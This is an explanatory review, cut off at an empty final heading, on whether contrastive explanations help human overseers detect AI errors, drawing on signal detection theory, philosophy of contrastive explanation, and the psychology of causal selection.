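# Do contrastive explanations help human overseers detect errors in AI outputs?

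## What an overseer does, and how error detection is measured

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and can accept, correct or reject it. For example, a radiologist in an emergency department opens a CT scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has already highlighted a bright patch and given a high probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). The tool is usually right, but when it is wrong and the radiologist accepts its finding, the patient may be treated for a bleed that isn't there.

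Many AI tools can also give reasons for their output. Philosophers and psychologists have long held that people want reasons that answer "why this rather than that?", and many researchers have inferred that AI systems should give contrastive explanations of this kind. But the radiologist's job is to catch mistakes, and an explanation can suit the way people think without helping them do that. The question is whether contrastive explanations make an overseer (the person checking the AI's output) more likely to notice wrong answers without also making them reject right ones.

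### Three explanations under one name

Papers use the word "contrastive" for at least three different things, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the others. Fresh blood and calcium deposits both look bright on CT, though calcium is usually denser. Suppose the tool labels a bright patch on the scan "haemorrhage". The simplest explanation would list the features that counted towards that output: the patch is bright, it lies deep in the brain, its density is in the range for blood, and the tissue around it is swollen. This explanation is non-contrastive because it names no alternative.

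A strictly contrastive explanation would read: "haemorrhage rather than calcification, because the patch is less dense than calcium usually is and the tissue around it is swollen." Philosophers call the thing to be explained (here, haemorrhage) the fact and the alternative (calcification) the foil. The explanation leaves out brightness and position because a calcium deposit could explain them just as well, but the remaining features all still support the tool's answer.

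A two-sided explanation makes a case for each answer. It would support haemorrhage by citing the density and the swelling, and calcification by citing the patch's sharp edge and its position in a region where calcium often collects. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) calls this a contrastive explanation. In that study, ChatGPT explained once why a claim was true and once why it was false, and participants read both explanations. They did not see the model's own verdict, whereas participants given the ordinary explanation did. The two groups therefore differed both in the arguments they read and in whether they had a recommendation to follow.

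A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "had the patch been twice as dense, the output would have been calcification." This describes the tool's behavior, so it can be accurate even when the tool's output about the patient is wrong.

Researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, as Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They add that the distinction blurs in tasks with only two possible answers. If the tool can only output "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage", there is one possible foil, and the features that separate it from the fact are more or less the features whose change would flip the output. With a third possible answer, the two kinds of explanation differ more clearly.

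### What oversight consists of

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a radiology case like the one above to describe what overseers do. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, an agreed standard or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms rarer or milder. This can happen when a person takes over from a failing system (handover), spots a bad output and decides whether to override it (error detection), or relies on the system so selectively that the two together do better than either alone (synergy). Contrastive explanations bear mostly on error detection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can be effective only if people detect errors reliably, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

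An overseer needs to do more than notice errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) take four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation can add to the knowledge but can't do much about the other three, which often matter more. When domain experts in the study checked an AI's grading of student tests, they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that operators may also hold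 back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

Overseers' mistakes can also affect more than the case they are reviewing. AI developers use people's judgements of outputs to train models, so a judge's systematic errors can end up in the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this as a distinct problem. It is most severe in scalable oversight, where people cannot efficiently judge the AI's work.

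*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text) will require companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it or stop the system. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

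*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about over-reliance. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and record whether they detect and override incorrect outputs. The checklist is cheaper, but an overseer who catches no errors could pass it. The empirical test needs a good measure of error detection.

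### Why liking, trust and accuracy won't do

Participants' ratings of how clear an explanation is, how much they like it and how far they trust the tool are the easiest measures to collect, but a fluent case for a wrong answer can score highly on all of them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Ratings also only loosely predict whether people follow the AI, which is not a failure when its advice is good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to take its advice, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

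Overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, combines the cases where the AI was right with the cases where it was wrong, so it can be high even when people miss the AI's errors. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts every output without reading it is 80% accurate but detects no errors. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who read an AI explanation were about as accurate overall as people who read Wikipedia passages (74% and 73%). On claims where the explanation was wrong, however, accuracy was 35% for those who read the explanation and 54% for those who read the passages.

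It is better to measure cases where the AI is wrong separately from cases where it is right. Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" for accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. Rejecting and correcting are the same in a yes/no task, but with more possible answers, an overseer can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Overreliance gets most of the attention, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as the most frequent kind of error in experiments. Taken alone, though, it is a misleading measure, because an overseer can reduce it to zero by rejecting every answer.

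### Hits, false alarms and the overseer's threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies it to people who confirm or reject information that an AI has extracted.

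Count the rejection of a wrong output as a hit, and the rejection of a right output as a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The rate of overreliance is then 1 − H, and the rate of underreliance is F. The theory assumes that every output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Right outputs and wrong outputs produce two overlapping bell curves of suspicion, equally wide, with the curve for wrong outputs further up the scale, and the overseer rejects whatever lies above some threshold. Two numbers describe the situation:

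d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The discrimination d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The response bias c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when the overseer is reluctant to reject and negative when they reject readily.

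The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit, and studies define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's advice, the reverse of the convention used here. In the word puzzles in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a hit means spotting a theme that is really there, whatever the AI recommended.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Two overseers each check 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

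| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 7 | 11 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 10 | 22 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 77 | 69 |
| Hit rate H | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Discrimination d′ | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Response bias c | 0.77 | 0.24 |

B catches four more errors than A but also rejects 12 more correct outputs, so B makes eight fewer correct decisions overall. B is no better than A at telling right outputs from wrong ones and differs only in having a lower threshold for rejecting them. If A is a typical overseer without an explanation and B is the same overseer with one, a researcher who looked only at overreliance would see it fall from 65% to 45%. The researcher might well conclude that the explanation helped, when it only made the overseer more suspicious. Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations caused this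 kind of shift, moving people's thresholds with no significant change in their accuracy.

Estimates of discrimination are noisy when there are few wrong outputs. With 20 wrong outputs and 80 right ones, the standard error of d′ for A or B is a little over 0.3, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.72 is too small to be meaningful, and even a gap of 0.5 could be due to chance. The formula also fails when either rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count, so that H becomes (hits + 0.5)/(wrong outputs + 1), and they advise estimating d′ across several tasks. However, the corrected formula gives an overseer who accepts all 100 outputs a d′ of about 0.5, even though that overseer has not discriminated between right and wrong outputs at all.

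### When catching more errors pays

Whether B's suspicion is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong. Call the AI's error rate e. Suppose that an explanation raises overseers' accuracy on wrong outputs by G and lowers it on right outputs by L. Wrong outputs make up a share e of the total and right ones a share 1 − e, so overall accuracy changes by

eG − (1 − e)L

and this is positive only when

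e > L/(L + G)

In the step from A to B, G is 0.20 and L is 0.15, so the break-even error rate is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. The AI in the example errs only 20% of the time, so the explanation lowers accuracy. An experimenter who showed people equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which is an efficient way to gather data on errors, would find that the explanation raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. In a hospital where the tool errs once in 20 cases, the same explanation would lower the same people's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

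That calculation assumes that H and F stay constant when the error rate changes, which is doubtful. AISI warns in its agenda that people find it hard to keep paying attention when the work they see is almost faultless, so H may well fall as errors become rarer.

It also treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. If a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even error rate drops to L/(L + kG). With k = 5 it is 13%, so B becomes the better overseer of an AI that errs 20% of the time. The table supports the same conclusion. B catches four more errors but raises 12 more false alarms, so B is preferable once a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

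Peh and colleagues give a general rule for setting the threshold. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and 20% of outputs are wrong, the overseer should reject an output only if the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. An overseer with a d′ of 0.75, roughly that of A and B, would then reject one or two of the 20 wrong outputs and about one of the 80 right ones. Their accuracy would be barely above the 80% they would get by accepting everything, so rewarding them for accuracy alone would in effect encourage them to stop checking. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to one to one and the best c is 0, a lower threshold than either A's or B's.

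So whether a shift in the threshold helps or hurts depends on the error rate and on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which vary between workplaces. An increase in d′ is useful much more widely. If false alarms stayed at 10 in 80, an explanation that raised A's d′ from 0.77 to 1.5 would increase the errors caught from 7 to about 13 of the 20.

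## Contrastive explanation in philosophy

The case for contrastive explanation began with the observation that the same words can express different questions, depending on an unspoken alternative called the foil. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in 1981, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly.

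*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) bases a theory on this kind of ambiguity. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the proposition that needs explaining. The contrast class is a set containing the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation fixes what kind of reason would count. If "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means "rather than the pear", the answer might be that Eve offered him an apple. If it means "rather than refusing it", the answer has to give a motive. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. "Why does blood circulate?" can be answered with a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues), depending on which the asker wants.

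Van Fraassen's theory puts almost no limits on the relevance relation. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that anything could then explain anything, and that any limit strong enough to prevent this would commit van Fraassen to an objective virtue of theories beyond fitting the observations, which he rejects. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) disputes the wider view that context determines both which factors are relevant and what the contrast is. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, and Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, set a firmer limit by requiring an answer to give information about causes.

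### How the foil changes the explanation

In Lipton's example, Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude. If Johnson thrives in thin air and Christie doesn't, the altitude can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. It doesn't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams is also an altitude specialist. The altitude helped Johnson equally in both comparisons, which differ only in the foil, the alternative winner Johnson is compared with.

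This refutes the simplest theory of contrast, which says that we explain why Johnson won and add that nobody else could have won as well. If that were right, whatever explained Johnson's victory over Christie would also explain his victory over Williams. The theory also doesn't apply when the fact and the foil could both have happened. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. A lack of food reserves may explain why India, rather than other countries with the same drought, had a famine, even though famine in one country doesn't prevent famine in another.

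Lipton argues that people who ask why something happened often want to know what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't happened, and that this question is too vague without a foil. Johnson could have lost in countless ways, and specifying that Christie would have won instead narrows them down. A foil can also hold part of the past fixed. Comparing India with other drought-stricken countries sets the drought aside and leaves the difference in reserves. The comparison also sets aside similarities that the asker doesn't know about.

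The practical benefit of contrastive explanation is clearest in diagnosis. If a car is emitting black smoke, a complete list of the causes would include many that also make the engine run, and a driver who removed one of those might stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads to the fault. Overseers also look for faults, but unlike the driver, who can see the smoke, they may not already know that something is wrong.

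### Two accounts and a test case

Lewis observes that every event has an enormous causal history. The causes of a car crash can include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Explaining the crash means giving some information about this history, and a foil indicates which information is wanted. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. So, to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred.

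In the standard test case, Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he has paresis and Jones does not, and Lewis's condition accepts the explanation. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain the difference, but it still meets the condition. It caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's, because Jones would have got paresis from his own infection. Lipton points out that the same problem arises if Monash and Oxford both invited Lewis. Repairing the condition by considering invitations in general, rather than the particular one, would rule out good explanations. Even if only Monash had invited Lewis, a trip to Oxford would presumably have needed an invitation too, so invitations in general could not explain his choice.

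Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition, compares what actually happened in the two cases, as a controlled experiment does. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P for which there is no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Here P is Smith's paresis, and not-Q is the absence of paresis in Jones, who serves as the control. Syphilis explains the contrast if Smith had it and Jones didn't. If both had it, one must find some other difference between them.

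The condition works well for paresis because there are two patients to compare. It works less well when the two outcomes are alternatives in a single case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to go up. Lipton admits this difficulty, and also that the condition needs a principled account of what "corresponding" means. The fact that Cambridge didn't invite Lewis, for example, doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

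Chance can prevent a contrastive explanation even when comparing two patients, since only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis. If Smith and Jones had the same infection and Smith developed paresis through bad luck, there is no difference to cite. Lewis accepts this kind of result. He holds that one can explain why a chance event happened, because it has causes, but never why it happened rather than the other possible outcome, however uneven the odds.

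Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, disagrees. If a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads, the bias seems to explain why it landed heads rather than tails, although there is only one coin and one toss. Sober therefore drops the demand for separate histories. On this account X explains why P rather than Q if X describes causes of both P and not-Q, and if

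Pr_X(P) > Pr_X(Q)

where Pr_X is the probability that X gives to each outcome. A fair coin fails this test, so its fairness can't explain why it landed heads. The account agrees with Lipton about Smith and Jones when only Smith had syphilis. But it also implies that syphilis does not explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying healthy, because most people with syphilis never get it. The same applies to a language model that picks each word by a weighted draw: if two words were equally likely, nothing about the model explains why it produced one rather than the other.

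### A definition for algorithms

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Tim Miller (2018) turned the difference condition into a formal definition for AI systems, partly because psychologists had found that people explain things to each other in contrasts. The definition uses structural causal models, in which each variable either takes its value from outside the model or is a function of other variables. A situation (M, u) consists of a model M and a context u, which sets the outside values.

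Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define an ordinary cause. A set of values X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if it meets three conditions. First, both X = x and φ hold in the situation. Second, changing X to some other values, while holding a chosen set of other variables at their actual values, would have made φ false. Third, no smaller subset of X meets the first two conditions.

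Miller's example is a program that classifies images of arthropods by five features.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |

A contrastive cause of "φ rather than ψ" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. X = x must be at least part of an actual cause of φ. The foil ψ must be false, and X = y must be at least part of a cause of ψ in some hypothetical setting of the same model. The two halves may not share any values (the difference condition), and the pair must include every variable that qualifies.

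The answer to "why bee rather than fly?" is that the image shows a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The six legs are also a cause of the output "bee", but the explanation omits them because a fly has six legs too. If the foil is a beetle, the explanation also includes the number of eyes. If the foil is a spider, all five features differ, so the explanation includes them all. A contrastive explanation is therefore short only when the foil is similar to the fact.

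Miller proves that changing the contrasting features to the foil's values would change the output to the foil. The second half of the pair is therefore also a counterfactual explanation. Changing only some of these features may not be enough. For example, an image with two wings and a stinger matches no row of the table, so the program would output "unknown". The definition also works better than Lipton's in cases like the thermometer, because the missing second history can be derived from the causal model. However, whoever gives the explanation has to know that model, which is easy for a table with four rows.

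Miller also distinguishes two questions that the paresis case conflates. "Why P rather than Q?" concerns a single situation and a foil that never happened, such as why the program labelled this image a bee rather than a fly. "Why P but Q?" compares two things that both happened, such as why it labelled this image a bee but that one a fly. The second question can also compare two versions of a program, in which case the answer may be that a function changed between them. An overseer who sees the tool treat two similar scans differently faces the second kind of question, and the second scan is evidence of how the tool actually behaves.

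The question about Smith and Jones also belongs to the second kind. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, goes further and splits it into two questions: why did Smith get paresis rather than stay healthy, and why did Jones stay healthy rather than get paresis? One generalisation about syphilis answers both, but we have to apply it twice.

### Must every explanation have a foil?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel held that every explanation is contrastive. Several philosophers have argued that contrast is not fundamental, because one can analyse "why P rather than Q?" in terms of ordinary questions without a foil. Gijsbers sets out the main proposals. Temple and Carroll take the question to mean "why P and not Q?", which one answers by explaining P and explaining not-Q. Ruben adds that P and not-Q must be relevant to each other, for instance because P prevented Q. Strevens requires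 a true causal account of P and an account of the most likely way for Q to have happened. Every actual event that conflicts with the second account must be a cause of P. Hitchcock proposes explaining P while taking it for granted that either P or Q occurred.

Gijsbers tests these proposals with an example of Lipton's. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If that is right, one can explain "P rather than Q" without explaining P, and the first three analyses fail. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe and offers another example, in which someone who keeps sticking a knife into their own hand says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. That may explain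 why they chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why they are stabbing themselves.

Sober has a different objection to Temple and Carroll. If Sutton could have robbed only one of a bank, a sweet shop and a bar, then "and not the sweet shop" and "and not the bar" each add nothing to "he robbed the bank". On the conjunctive analysis, the two contrasts would therefore need the same explanation. But their explanations could differ. Perhaps he preferred the bank to the sweet shop because it had more money, and to the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them.

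The *Jumpers* case is not a counterexample to Hitchcock's analysis, because Lipton's preference does explain his choice, given that he went to one of the two plays. Sober still objects that Hitchcock's test is too weak. A factor passes if it changes the probability of P, given P or Q, even if it makes P less likely.

Humphreys and Markwick offer counterexamples from the other side, arguing that someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. One could always add "rather than not burning green", but as Ruben complains, that adds nothing to the question.

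Gijsbers's solution is that a question with no foil asks for everything that made a difference to P, and a contrastive explanation gives part of this complete answer. Nobody ever gives the complete answer. Suppose a man falls past a third-floor window. The law of gravity and the fact that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier were sufficient for this. They explain why he didn't stop in mid-air, but not why he was outside the building. If Gijsbers is right, the dispute is mostly about wording. Either way, contrastive explanations are easier to give because they leave things out, usually including any reason to think that the answer must be either P or Q.

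### The trouble with absences

People often explain an event by something that didn't happen. For example, the milk went off because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. But the Queen didn't put it back either, and if she had, the milk would have been fine. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) ask why only Clover's omission explains the sour milk.

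Lipton's wording of the difference condition doesn't fit omissions well. It requires something present in the history of the fact and missing from the history of the foil. When Daisy's plant dies because she didn't water it, the watering is missing from the history of the fact instead. Allowing absences in either history would make Daisy's omission count, but it might also make everyone else's failure to water the plant count.

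Lavelle and colleagues reply that an explanation accounts for a difference between two outcomes by citing a difference between their histories, which can be a presence or an absence. Anyone who can ask why P rather than Q can also ask why not-Q rather than P, so a presence in one answer becomes an absence in the other. The foil determines which absences are explanatory. The natural foil for the dead plant is a living plant in a house that Daisy looks after as usual. Daisy waters that plant, but the Queen stays away in both histories, so her absence doesn't explain the death. Likewise, the absence of nerve gas explains why these people are alive only if they are compared with people whom nerve gas is killing.

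The reply depends on how one imagines the history of a foil that never happened. Clover would have remembered the milk if a phone call about a job interview hadn't distracted her, so one could also trace the sour milk to the call. Lavelle and colleagues accept that this sort of contrast needs a method for constructing the foil's history. They propose testing the result by making the fact's history just like the foil's and checking whether the foil's outcome follows. If the plant was already rotting from too much water, watering it would not have saved it, so the failure to water it doesn't explain its death.

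When a tool cites a missing feature as the reason for its output, the explanation depends on someone's choice of which absences count. This matters for a brain scan, which lacks indefinitely many things. Miller's arthropod program avoids the problem because it has only five features, so nothing else can be absent.

### Explaining an output and justifying an answer

Explanation is factive, meaning that asking "why P?" assumes P is true. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that every alternative in the contrast class is false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. If someone asks why a conductor is warped when it isn't, the right response is to correct them. Sober likewise holds that a question with a false presupposition has no answer.

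Take the radiologist from the previous section, and suppose that the tool has output "haemorrhage" when the bright patch is really calcium. There are two questions to ask:

- Why did the tool output "haemorrhage" rather than "calcification"?
- Why is the patch a haemorrhage rather than a calcification?

The first question presupposes only that the tool produced this output, which it did. A true answer might be that the tool responded to the patch's density and to swelling in the tissue around it. The second question presupposes that the patient is bleeding, which is false, so no answer to it can be right. Yet the tool could give the same answer to both: "because of its low density and the swelling around it." This may accurately explain the tool's behaviour, but it is also an argument for a false conclusion about the patient. The radiologist can't tell from the wording which of the two is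 meant.

It is easy to confuse explaining a program's output with explaining the thing it classified. Miller asks why an algorithm classified an image as a bee rather than a fly, but is satisfied with an answer about the animal, that it is a bee, since it has four wings and a fly would have two. This does no harm in the example, because the table makes the program right by definition. Miller's formal definition also requires the person who receives the explanation to already accept the fact being explained. An overseer can accept that the program output "bee" just by reading the screen, but accepting that the animal is a bee means assuming that the output they were supposed to check is correct.

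Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* gives a reason to expect this slide. Khalifa compares explanations to what a flatmate says when challenged about the dirty dishes, which is usually an excuse or a justification. Someone who demands an explanation treats the other person as committed to a claim they haven't yet earned, and the other person responds by scaling the claim back or showing that they are entitled to it. On this view, a radiologist who asks "why haemorrhage?" is inviting a defence of the verdict. A defence helps catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the verdict is wrong.

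Adding a foil doesn't supply that, and it can also hide errors. In the *Jumpers* case, the preference for contemporary plays explained Lipton's choice only because he had gone to one play or the other. Similarly, "haemorrhage rather than calcification" can lead the radiologist to assume that the patch is one of the two. If it is really dye left over from an earlier procedure, the output is wrong even if everything the tool cites against calcium is correct.

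An answer can also be favoured over its foil and still be unlikely. In a numerical example from van Fraassen, ten hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.099, and a great many others share the remaining 0.01. New information then lowers the first hypothesis to 0.090 and the other nine to almost zero. This information is an excellent reason to favour the first hypothesis over any one of its rivals, even though that hypothesis is now slightly less likely than before and has a 91% chance of being false.

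Van Fraassen adds that a why-question arises only once the people asking it accept that the topic is true and its alternatives false. An overseer who hasn't made up their mind is still asking whether the patch on the scan is a haemorrhage, a calcification or something else, so the question of why it is one rather than the other doesn't yet arise. An explanation of the tool's output can still help if it gives them something to check against the scan. If the tool cites a low density, the radiologist can measure the patch, and a reading in the range for calcium would expose the mistake. But if the density really is low and the patch is calcium anyway, the explanation accurately describes how the tool reached its answer and makes that wrong answer more convincing.

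## How people select causes and what explaining does to judgement

Psychologists have studied which causes people mention when they explain something and how explaining affects their beliefs. This research bears on whether an accurate explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Which causes people cite

People mention only a few of an event's many causes, and which ones they mention can depend on who they are. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a death in a road accident. A physician would attribute it to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right. Philosophers call the choice among such causes causal selection. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*,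 Franklin-Hall writes that John Stuart Mill thought this choice capricious and that most philosophers since have expected it to depend on the interests of whoever is asking. Franklin-Hall disagrees, and proposes that a trade-off between abstraction and stability can settle the choice on principle.

Germund Hesslow, a philosopher and neurophysiologist, argued that people can't be selecting causes arbitrarily, because different people tend to select the same ones. Hesslow's chapter in *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (Hilton, 1988) treats the thing to be explained as a difference between an object and a comparison group, much as Lipton does. A different comparison needs a different explanation, as in Lipton's race.

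People often ask "why?" without naming a comparison. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people then compare the event with the normal case. Suppose a fast, heavily loaded train crashes at a bent rail. If trains normally carry that load at that speed without crashing, people call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and load as background conditions.

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, tested this idea against the dominant theory of the time, that people look for whatever varies with the effect. Some participants read that Ralph trips over Linda when they dance and nearly always has, that almost everyone else trips over her too, and that he trips over almost every other partner. Others read a story with the same structure, in which Sally buys something in a supermarket, as almost everyone does there and as she does in almost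 every other supermarket. Nothing varies in either story, so the older theory predicts that people will find no particular cause. Participants found none for Sally's purchase, but they decided that something was special about Ralph and something was special about Linda, presumably that both are clumsy. The story left out whether other people trip over other partners, and participants filled the gap with their knowledge that dancers don't usually trip.

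Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found a similar effect with a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. Participants imagined being in his family and completed a sentence that began "if only". They tended to undo the unusual event in their version. When they imagined being in the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done. So the cause people pick depends on whose perspective they take, even when the facts are the same.

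Later accounts try to say what "abnormal" means. Cheng and Novick (1992) kept the older idea that causes vary along with their effects, but held that people check this only within the set of cases they have in mind. Within that set, they compare how often the effect E occurs with a factor C and without it:

ΔP = P(E | C) − P(E | not C)

Every forest has oxygen, so nobody thinking about forest fires compares forests that have it with forests that don't. People treat oxygen as an enabling condition rather than a cause. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would call an oxygen leak the cause of a fire.

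Norms about what people ought to do also affect which causes people select. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about an office that keeps pens for its administrative assistants. Professors aren't supposed to take them, although they usually do. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants were more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

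Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, propose that people imagine other ways things could have gone, favouring possibilities that are likely and close to what happened. They suggest that people then pick the factor that correlates most strongly with the effect across these possibilities. For example, a forest fire might need both lightning and dry leaves, which occur independently. If lightning strikes in 10% of the imagined cases and the leaves are dry in 90%, the correlation with fire is about 0.94 for lightning and 0.1 for dry leaves. On this account, people would see lightning as the cause because it is rarer, even though both factors are equally necessary.

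This is an efficient way to talk to someone who shares one's assumptions, but it could serve an overseer badly. If an AI tool's explanations followed the same pattern, they would leave out whatever its designers regard as normal. Suppose the tool mistook calcium for blood because the scanner was out of calibration. An explanation that cited only the patch's density and the swelling around it would omit the calibration fault, which the radiologist would need to know about.

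### Explanation as conversation

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that explainers follow the rules of ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had summarised these rules in four maxims: what one says should be true, informative, relevant and clear. In Hilton's model, an explainer first works out what caused the event, then fits the answer to the listener, partly by leaving out what the listener already knows.

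In Hilton's experiments, new information could make an explanation seem less relevant without making people doubt it. In one story, a man with lung cancer blames the factory where he works, which has nine times the cancer rate of comparable workplaces. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less convinced that the factory was to blame and rated that explanation as less relevant. In another story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine test in a watch factory, they believed the explanation "because the hammer hit it" as firmly as before, but rated it as less informative, less relevant and less good, presumably because a fault in the glass had become the better answer.

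If an explanation can become less relevant without seeming less true, then fitting one to what an overseer wants to know may also make them rate it more highly without making it more accurate.

The conversational view also implies that the explainer has to guess the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, used 15 short stories to test how people do this. In one, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. The questioner might mean "rather than Frank opening it", "rather than leaving it closed" or "rather than turning on the air conditioning". About 50 people chose the meaning they thought most likely. Of three other groups of about 50, one judged which event could happen next, one judged which was closest to what happened, and one judged which could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82,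 against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next).

People seem to infer the foil from what would surprise the questioner once the outcome is known. An overseer who finds a wrong output unsurprising may have no foil in mind. If the tool supplies one anyway, its explanation addresses a question the overseer hadn't asked, which could be useful because the overseer would otherwise have accepted the output.

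In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) formalise the conversational view and use the resulting theory to derive some of the effects of norms on causal judgement.

### Tests of contrast

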